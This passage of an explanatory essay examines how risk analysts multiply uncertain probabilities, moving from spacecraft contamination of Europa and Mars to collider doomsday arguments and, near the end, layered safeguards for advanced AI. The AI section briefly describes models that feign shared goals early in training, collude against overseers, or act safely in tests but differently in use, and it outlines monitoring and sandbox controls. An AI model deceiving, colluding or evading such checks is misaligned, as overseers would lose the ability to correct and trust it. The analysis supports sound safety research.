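**Survival on arrival.** Jupiter's radiation belts then kill more microbes, except where shielding or a layer of ice protects them. In the 2000 committee's worked example, flight and radiation together cut their number by a factor of a million to 100 billion, depending on the type of microbe.

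Clipper will fly past Europa dozens of times and isn't supposed to touch it. To contaminate the ocean, it would have to crash, and geological activity would then have to carry the wreckage down through the ice. On a cautious estimate, the surface is 20 million years old on average. If every patch is equally likely to be recycled at any time, the chance that a given patch will be recycled in the next 1,000 years is 1,000 / 20,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

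**Growth.** Most microbes have particular needs that Europa may not meet, but nobody can estimate the probability that they would grow there (Pg), so most studies cautiously set it to 1. NASA's definition of contamination has the same effect, because it includes even a single living organism in liquid water, whether or not it multiplies.

The worked example came to 3.8 in 100,000, which met the limit by a factor of less than three.

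### The case against multiplying

In 2012 another National Research Council committee advised NASA to stop multiplying these factors. It argued that nobody could confidently estimate them even to within orders of magnitude, except perhaps the chance of landing at a geologically active site. If the number of microbes at launch is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the final probability is at least that uncertain, so a margin of less than three means very little.

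The committee also found that the factors overlapped. Many of the microbes that die from vacuum and radiation during the flight would have been killed by Jupiter's radiation anyway, so counting both reductions in full counts some deaths twice. COSPAR's policy also let planners add further factors, as they did for the Juno mission to Jupiter. Since such factors are never more than 1, adding one can lower the estimated probability of contamination but never raise it.

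Overestimating the risk can also be expensive. Assuming that every microbe can grow anywhere might force NASA to sterilise, redesign or cancel a harmless mission.

The committee would allow multiplication only if data clearly established the value, variation and independence of every factor. Otherwise, planners should ask seven questions, each on the basis of current data:

1. Does the destination lack liquid water?
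2. Does it lack any chemical element that life on Earth needs?
3. Are its physical conditions too extreme for any known life?
4. Does it lack an accessible source of chemical energy?
5. Is the chance that the spacecraft will touch a habitable environment within 1,000 years below 1 in 10,000?
6. Would a lack of complex nutrients prevent damaged microbes from surviving?
7. Would heating the spacecraft to 60 °C for five hours kill every type of microbe that could grow there?

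If any of the first six answers is "yes", routine cleaning is enough. If only the last answer is "yes", sealed parts need the moderate heating. If every answer is "no", the whole spacecraft must be kept above 110 °C for 30 hours.

### Why NASA kept a numerical limit

NASA continued to require a probability below 1 in 10,000. Such a requirement "demands a probabilistic response", according to the *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024).

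There is a good argument for this beyond the wording of the rule. Suppose a spacecraft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a habitable environment, and biologists are 95% sure that no microbe aboard could survive there. If the two judgements are independent, the chance of contamination is 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. The mission fails the fifth of the seven questions. If 95% confidence isn't enough for a "yes" to the sixth, engineers may have to bake a spacecraft that already meets the limit. But if it is enough, a spacecraft certain to reach that environment would also pass, with a 5% chance of contaminating it, which is 500 times the limit. Yes-or-no questions avoid multiplying unreliable numbers, but somebody still has to decide how much confidence a "yes" requires.

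Baking can also damage components, and a less reliable spacecraft is more likely to crash into the moon that baking is meant to protect.

The Clipper team calculated the risk in three parts: the chance of an accidental crash, the chance that the ice carries wreckage down, and the chance that something aboard is still alive. Its early estimate was 1.5 in 10,000, just over the limit. At a workshop in November 2018, outside experts accepted the method but thought that several inputs were too pessimistic. The team then changed three of them: how debris would spread, when the spacecraft would ricochet off the ice, and how much radiation sterilises a surface. These changes brought the estimate within the limit.

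The estimate passed because the assumptions changed, and its uncertainty was far larger than the gap between 1.5 and 1. The new inputs may well be better, but this flexibility in choosing them is what worried the 2012 committee.

Still, the two sides' positions are closer than they appear. Most of Clipper's safety comes from the low chance of a crash and the slow recycling of the ice, which are close to the subject of the committee's fifth question. The least certain biological factors hardly affected the early result. With billions of microbes aboard, cleaning would have had to cut their number by a factor of more than 100 billion to noticeably lower the chance that at least one survived.

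### Samples from Mars

Bringing rocks back from Mars risks contaminating Earth instead. Planners of the joint American and European mission aimed for less than a one in a million chance that unsterilised Martian material would escape on Earth. This is 100 times stricter than the limit for Europa, which makes sense because an escape might harm life here. Meeting it would again depend on multiplying small probabilities. Two seals that each fail once in 1,000 landings would be just good enough if their failures were independent, but a hard landing could break both.

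NASA has no approved mission to collect the samples. Space.com's *Experts push back against cancellation of NASA's Mars sample return project* (2026) reports that projected costs had reached $11 billion when the Trump administration proposed cancelling the programme, and that the spending bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 didn't support it. According to Smith's *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (2026), a new team will start work in January 2027 and spend a year looking for alternatives. China plans to launch its own mission in 2028 and return samples in 2031, so it may have to solve the containment problem before NASA does.

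### Ten halvings with uncertain effects

A programme of repeated risk reduction also multiplies uncertain factors. Suppose the target is a thousand-fold reduction and there are ten measures, each of which leaves half the risk according to the best estimate. Assume that the error in each estimate is *lognormal*, meaning that the natural logarithm of the true share left follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each measure then has about a two-in-three chance of leaving between 30% and 82% of the risk, and an 8% chance of increasing it.

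Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The ten best estimates add up to −10 × 0.693 = −6.93, which leaves 1/1,024 of the risk. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is 0.5 × √10 = 1.58 instead of 5. The 90% range for the remaining risk is still wide, from 1/76 to 1/13,800 of the starting level.

The central estimate just meets the target, so the chance of meeting it is only about even. To be 95% confident, the number of measures n has to satisfy:

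0.693 × n − 1.645 × 0.5 × √n ≥ ln(1,000) = 6.91

Fourteen measures give 6.63 and fifteen give 7.21, so fifteen are needed.

| Measures | Median share of risk left | Mean share of risk left | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 293 | 51% |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 914 | 79% |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 1 in 1,613 | 88% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 5,025 | 96% |

The mean is higher than the median because the remaining risk can turn out ten times higher than expected but can't fall below zero.

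The mean is the right number to use for expected harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a programme has left an annual risk of 1 in a million, and a 10% chance that it has left 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in a million, but the probability of a catastrophe next year is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that probability comes from the less likely case. With ten measures, the mean is more than three times the target, and it takes thirteen to bring the mean below the target.

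The uncertainty about the Viking missions was similarly skewed. North, Judd and Pezier (1974), in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, estimated each lander's chance of contaminating Mars at 6 in a million. They thought further information had an even chance of lowering this estimate to less than 1 in a million, and a few per cent chance of raising it above the 1 in 10,000 limit.

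### One assumption behind all ten measures

The errors in a series of estimates may not be independent. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, use a thumbtack to explain the problem. Three people each think a dropped tack has a 50% chance of landing on its head. What is the chance of ten heads in ten drops?

- Someone who has tested the tack and knows that it behaves like a fair coin says 0.1%.
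- Someone who knows that it always lands the same way, but not which way, says 50%.
- Someone who considers every long-run frequency of heads equally likely says 9%.

The results of the tack drops are linked because they all depend on the same unknown fact about the tack, even though one drop doesn't physically affect the next. Two reactor pumps can fail together because of a shared physical cause, but estimates for different barriers can also be wrong together when the barriers themselves have nothing in common.

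Suppose each of ten measures leaves either 10% or 90% of the risk, with equal odds. On average, each leaves half. If the outcomes are independent, the expected remainder is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If one shared assumption decides them all, either every measure works well or every measure works badly:

expected remainder = ½ × 0.1^10 + ½ × 0.9^10 = about 17%

That is nearly 180 times higher, although the estimate for each measure hasn't changed. Reducing the expected remainder to 0.1% would take 59 such measures instead of ten. In the lognormal example, if all the errors were the same, no number of measures would give 95% confidence, because the 8% chance that every measure makes the risk worse limits confidence to 92%.

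Shared uncertainty can also lower a risk. If 100 microbes each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of colonising Mars, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If the only uncertainty is whether Mars can support any of them, that chance stays at 1 in 10,000 however many microbes there are. Contamination takes only one survivor, but a pathway with several barriers leads to catastrophe only if they all fail. The Sagan–Coleman formula can therefore overstate the risk by treating microbes as independent. The longer version can understate it by treating the causes of their death as independent.

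### Which factor to study first

If the errors are independent, their variances on the logarithmic scale add, so the largest error dominates. Suppose three factors are uncertain by factors of 2, 3 and 30, each measured as one standard deviation. Their product is uncertain by a factor of 38. Learning the first factor exactly would reduce this only to 36, but learning the third would reduce it to less than 4.

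Research on an uncertain factor is useful only if it is feasible and could change the decision, so the most uncertain factor isn't always the most useful one to study. North and colleagues varied the inputs to their Viking model and found that the result was especially sensitive to whether microbes would find usable water and survive being blown to it. The result also depended on whether microbes that had survived sterilisation could grow in Martian conditions. Researchers could test that growth in a laboratory on Earth, but few had tried until shortly before the paper.

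If many estimates rest on one assumption, that assumption is usually the first thing to test. In the ten-measure example, finding it false would show that 35% of the risk remained and that more measures of the same kind would achieve little.

For Clipper, one important input was a judgment about how long to protect Europa's ocean. NASA counts contamination only within about 1,000 years, a period chosen because 100 years seemed too short for exploring the outer planets and nobody had a solid reason for 10,000. With a limit of 10,000 years, the chance that a given patch of ice is recycled within the period would rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 2,000. More research on Europa could improve the estimate of how fast the ice moves, but it can't determine how long the ocean should be protected.

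## Particle colliders: error in the safety argument itself

A particle collider accelerates two beams of protons or atomic nuclei almost to the speed of light and makes them collide, so that physicists can study the debris. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in 1999, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, in 2008, might destroy the Earth. Nobody could stop the destruction once it had begun, so a collider has no equivalent of the barriers between a fault and a disaster in a reactor. Its safety depends on arguments that the destruction can't begin, and physicists have layered these arguments much as engineers layer a reactor's pumps and valves.

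### Three ways to destroy the Earth

The strangelet scare grew out of an attempt to reassure people. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, some people had asked whether RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it wouldn't, but he mentioned another speculative danger, which he called "not plausible", and the press took it up. Brookhaven then commissioned a safety review from four physicists, including Wilczek. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possibilities:

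- A *black hole* forms and swallows the matter around it.
- Empty space turns out not to be in its lowest energy state, and a collision tips it into a lower one. This *vacuum decay* would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
- The collider makes a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. If it had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet.

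The reviewers focused mostly on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. A disaster would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that strangelets last long enough and be negatively charged, and that RHIC be able to make such a strangelet. The reviewers found each condition unlikely. They estimated the chance that RHIC would ever make one typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 in 10^35, using a model fitted to data from earlier accelerators.

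### Collisions that have already happened

Physicists also had evidence that depended less on theories of strange matter. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei over ten years. About 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, and none has set off vacuum decay.

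For strangelets, the reviewers looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron in its surface about 10^28 times without destroying it. But this argument has a gap, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might break up before it came to rest, while one made by two opposing beams could be nearly stationary.

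Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed that gap by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into clouds of gas, end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, the risk from RHIC had to be below about 2 in a billion a year. But this argument doesn't cover a strangelet that lasts much longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form, which could destroy the Earth without ever reaching a star.

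The two arguments have different gaps. A short-lived strangelet would have had time to destroy the Moon, and a slow, long-lived one would have destroyed stars. Together, the arguments leave open only strangelets that are slow and decay within a particular range of times. Jaffe and colleagues thought this combination contrived, but conceded that no purely empirical limit covered the worst case.

### Black holes at the LHC

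*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory soon undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why accelerators couldn't make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to produce microscopic black holes.

CERN's safety review, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, starts with cosmic rays again. They have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. Because of the difference in speed, the review adds further arguments, which come largely from Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. For a black hole from the LHC to destroy the Earth, all of the following would have to be true:

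1. Extra dimensions exist and make gravity strong enough for the LHC to produce black holes.
2. The black holes don't decay. Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that they would radiate themselves away almost instantly, and more general quantum principles also imply rapid decay.
3. They lose their electric charge. Otherwise cosmic rays would have left billions of them trapped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.
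4. They grow fast enough to matter before the Sun dies.
5. They somehow spare white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, where even fast black holes would get stuck.

A black hole's growth depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength, and the last two arguments together cover every possible distance. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Both arguments apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so neither limit has to be exact.

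### How low would the risk have to be?

The RHIC papers called their bounds reassuring without first discussing what risk would be acceptable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. The table applies his method to the main bounds.

| Evidence | Highest risk it allows over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
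|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron striking iron below RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars: the Earth destroyed quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Stars: the Earth destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: gold striking iron below RHIC's energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron striking iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold striking iron at RHIC's energy | No limit | |

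For the Moon, the bound gets weaker as the natural collisions get closer to the planned ones.

Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. These figures are upper bounds, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. But he argued that if a bound is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would run the experiment if the risk were that high.

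Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were 2 in a billion a year, the cumulative risk over that time would be about 63%.

Kent based his own limit on British rules for radioactive waste, which called for less than a 1 in a million chance a year of an event that might kill about five people. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger than five, so the equivalent limit for an event that would kill everyone is about 1 in 10^15 a year. The bound from stars was two million times higher and would have to be halved about 21 times to reach that limit.

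Counting future generations widens the gap. If ten billion people live at any one time, each for a century, and humanity lasts another billion years, a catastrophe now would prevent 10^17 lives, about ten million times the present population. Including those lives lowers Kent's limit to 1 in 10^22 a year, another 23 halvings. Kent called this calculation crude. By the same reasoning, even a tiny chance that the research would one day save many future lives becomes valuable.

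One of the physicists, Alvaro De Rújula, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. This is a poor answer, since regulators routinely weight a probability by the harm, as the Dutch do for floods. Jaffe and colleagues originally said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the claim, declined to set an acceptable limit, and based their case on theory. Kent thought this an adequate scientific response. But he understood that the US government had approved RHIC based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

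Some people at Brookhaven and CERN considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Hellman uses a similar comparison for nuclear war. Kent answered the asteroid test by arguing that the fact that everyone alive will die anyway wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. He was more sympathetic to the objection that he had ignored the benefits of research. He thought benefits might make a risk worth taking but couldn't make it negligible.

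### The floor under a small probability

Neither Kent's limits nor the physicists' bounds allow for a mistake in the safety argument itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

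Suppose a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

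| Report's figure | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Going from one in a billion to 1 in 10^40 takes 103 halvings of the calculated risk, but in the table it lowers the total risk by only about 0.1%. Likewise, in a programme of repeated halving, once the calculated risk is well below the floor, further calculated reductions achieve almost nothing unless they also make the argument more reliable.

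The model behind a collider safety argument may be missing something, whereas analysts of spacecraft contamination trusted their model and put a range on each number in it.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail.

The theory behind an argument can be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, and his answer was about a hundred times too low.

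**Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics but had neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7.

**Calculation.** Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

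To gauge how often whole arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, though they accept that physics may be more reliable than medicine. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. The supernova argument has about 30, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

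In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in using the Earth's survival as evidence that colliders are safe. People can only observe a planet that has survived, even if planet-destroying disasters are common, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. RHIC had been running for five years by then. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound on the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year, so finding the flaw didn't reveal a larger danger.

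### When a second argument helps

A second argument lowers the floor if it can still be sound when the first is flawed. Take two arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and keep the risk at 1 in 1,000 if both are flawed:

- If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail together one time in a million, and the floor falls from one in a million to one in a billion.
- If a flaw in the first gives the second a one in ten chance of being flawed, the floor falls only to one in ten million.
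- If both depend on the same doubtful premise and have no other weakness, the floor stays at one in a million.

Adding safety arguments doesn't remove a weakness they all share, just as a third reactor pump hardly helps when one cause can disable all three. Kent warned that the theoretical and empirical cases for RHIC's safety weren't independent. Physicists need theory to work out how a strangelet would travel through the Moon, so if the theory is wrong, the empirical bound may be wrong too.

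Dependence between safety arguments can also help, since the failure of the decay argument would strengthen the charge argument. The process that would remove a black hole's charge relies on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If Hawking was wrong, we should therefore expect black holes to keep their charge, and those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth.

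The CERN review was not an independent check of the dense-star calculation it relied on, because Mangano wrote that study with Giddings and was also one of the five people who wrote the review. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. Kent had suggested something similar in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he took the role of the contrarian team.

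Experiments can test some of the premises. RHIC's results fitted a model in which a collision is like a furnace, and a cold, fragile strangelet is about as likely to form in it as an ice cube. This result mattered because Dar and colleagues had calculated that their supernova argument left a safety margin some 50,000 times smaller for the LHC than for RHIC. Ellis and colleagues said the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial test of the model. Those collisions are about one two-hundred-millionth of the planned total, so almost all of the exposure would come after the test.

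### Does a flaw make the catastrophe likely?

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make its conclusion false. Jaffe and colleagues stressed that the assumptions needed for the cosmic-ray bounds to fail wouldn't make a dangerous strangelet any easier to produce. Even if every bound failed, the four unlikely conditions would still have to hold for a catastrophe to occur. In the last row of the earlier table, the risk given a flaw is one in a million, and the total is only twice the report's figure.

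Ord and colleagues reply that hardly anyone knows how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety argument were flawed. For the LHC, they suppose for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk given a flaw must then be below about 0.15%, and they consider it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. If the limit were one expected death, the risk given a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 650,000.

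They also apply the point to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million gives a total risk of about one in ten million.

Their error rates are less useful for estimating the risk given a flaw, because most mistakes don't undermine the conclusion. An arithmetic slip may change the calculated bound even though the actual risk is no higher, whereas missing physics could mean that the actual risk is higher too. Suppose an argument that gives a risk of one in a billion has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmless slip and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a theoretical error that would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000. The total risk is about one in ten million, and nearly all of it comes from the theoretical error, although the slip is a hundred times more likely. Rechecking the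 arithmetic would barely lower that total, but a second argument that didn't use the same theory could lower it substantially.

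## Advanced AI: layered safeguards and proposed risk limits

A collider's safety depends on argument alone, because its operators could do nothing if it started to destroy the Earth. Developers of advanced AI can also set up barriers by training a system to behave well, restricting what it can access, monitoring what it does and switching it off. But a capable system may find gaps in those barriers, and a new system replaces it every few months.

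The catastrophes that developers worry about could happen in at least two ways. People might use a model to build a weapon or attack computer networks. Or a model might do serious harm that nobody asked for because it doesn't behave as its developers intended, a problem researchers call *misalignment*. A safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the other. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses won't stop an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, from breaking into a server.

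### Why developers use several imperfect safeguards

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts, concluded in 2025 that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) quotes that finding to explain why developers have stopped looking for one perfect technique. The report's 2026 edition also recommends layering safeguards. According to Sharma, in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, the report warns that models are getting harder to test before release as they become more capable, and that a model may behave safely in a test but differently in use.

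The usual layers are:

- training, which makes harmful behaviour less likely in the first place;
- testing, which looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release;
- access limits, which control who can use a model and which tools it can use;
- monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble while the model runs;
- security, which keeps outsiders from stealing the model and keeps the model inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment;
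- response to incidents, which limits the damage and fixes the cause.

The relative strength of these layers changes as a model moves from training to wider use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. Once more people can use the model, its training and the controls built around it matter more. A pathway may therefore have fewer strong barriers at any one stage than the full list suggests.

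Some layers also work only if somebody acts in time. OpenAI designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That would help against an attack that takes days, but much less against one that takes ten minutes.

### Capability thresholds and risk limits

Most developers decide when to add safeguards by setting *capability thresholds*. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the safeguards must keep ordinary users from easily getting that help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit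 that evaluates AI systems, compares the policies of twelve developers, most of which use thresholds of this kind.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the requirement also applies during development. OpenAI first classified a model as "Critical" in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

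In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model without confirming that the model had reached the capability threshold for them. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Such thresholds reduce risk only if developers keep the commitments attached to them, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

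A *risk limit* sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, as nuclear regulators' limits do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model crosses the threshold for helping novices build a weapon. Its safeguards block 99% of attempts to get that help, and 1% of the people who get it carry out an attack. If 1,000 people each try once a year, we should expect an attack about once in ten years. If only ten people do, we should expect one about once in 1,000 years. The risk differs a hundredfold even though the threshold and the safeguards are the same.

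In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed using both risk limits and capability thresholds. A company would first decide what probability of harm it can accept, then use that limit to work out which capabilities call for which safeguards. For everyday decisions it would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They thought regulators were ultimately better placed than companies to set the limits, and that the limits should guide decisions more directly if the estimates improve.

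The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes some way towards this. Developers who sign it must define in advance how they will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. Their criteria must be measurable and include capability levels, but probability estimates are optional. A company can therefore comply without saying what chance of catastrophe it would accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under the EU's AI Act and a similar Californian law.

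No major developer seems to have published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, though some have published other numbers. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a target of answering fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. This measures how well one barrier works. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how many people make such requests and what they can do with the answers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised companies for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification.

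OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, again focuses on capability. It calls for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. It favours thresholds based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a one in ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and raising that chance to one in five lowers its perplexity to 5.

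Perplexity is convenient because it gives one number for general ability, but nobody knows how much the risk of catastrophe rises when perplexity falls from 10 to 5. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

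### Seven techniques and the conditions that defeat them

Stacking safeguards works best if they fail in different circumstances. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai tried to find out whether seven ways of training or designing a safe AI system do. They considered seven conditions that could defeat such techniques:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept what safety costs, such as a less capable system.
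- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** checking a piece of work is about as difficult as doing it.
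- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

They then judged, from theory and published experiments, which conditions each technique might not survive.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the highly rated ones | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
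| AI feedback | A model does the rating, using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue, and a human judge picks the winner | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change patterns inside a model that are linked to traits such as dishonesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
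| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and training builds their combined skill into a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation; perhaps early deception and collusion |
| "Scientist AI" | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own | Cost; perhaps capability jumps and collusion |

Three of the "perhaps" entries are cases where Dung and Mai's table is inconsistent with their text. In the table, they mark neither deception nor collusion as a failure condition for iterated amplification, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also mark capability jumps as unclear for Scientist AI in the table but call them a failure condition in the text.

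The cheap techniques have the most in common. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all fit into the way companies already build their models, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. Counting the conditions that may defeat every technique in a stack shows how little they add to one another:

| Techniques in the stack | Conditions that may defeat all of them |
|---|---|
| Human feedback alone | 5 |
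| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | 5 |
| Those three and debate | 4 |
| Those three and representation engineering | 2 |
| Those three, debate and representation engineering | 1 |

By this count, adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong training to human feedback achieves nothing. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only weakness they clearly share is bad generalisation. Dung and Mai consider bad generalisation one of the most pressing research topics, because it affects every technique except Scientist AI.

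Dung and Mai also conclude that a fairly unreliable technique can be worth more than a better one if its failures correlate only weakly with those of existing techniques. Scientist AI and iterated amplification look attractive for this reason. Companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to pay for them, but Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

Some of these techniques may not be compatible with each other. As far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into a leading general-purpose model, and Scientist AI would need a different training method.

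The count is also weak because it treats every condition as equally likely. If bad generalisation were ten times as likely as the other conditions put together, removing the others would hardly lower the risk. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they deliberately left out monitoring, testing and legal controls. Those layers may fail in different circumstances from the training techniques, so a real set of safeguards could be better than the table suggests.

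### What overlapping layers are worth

Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion.

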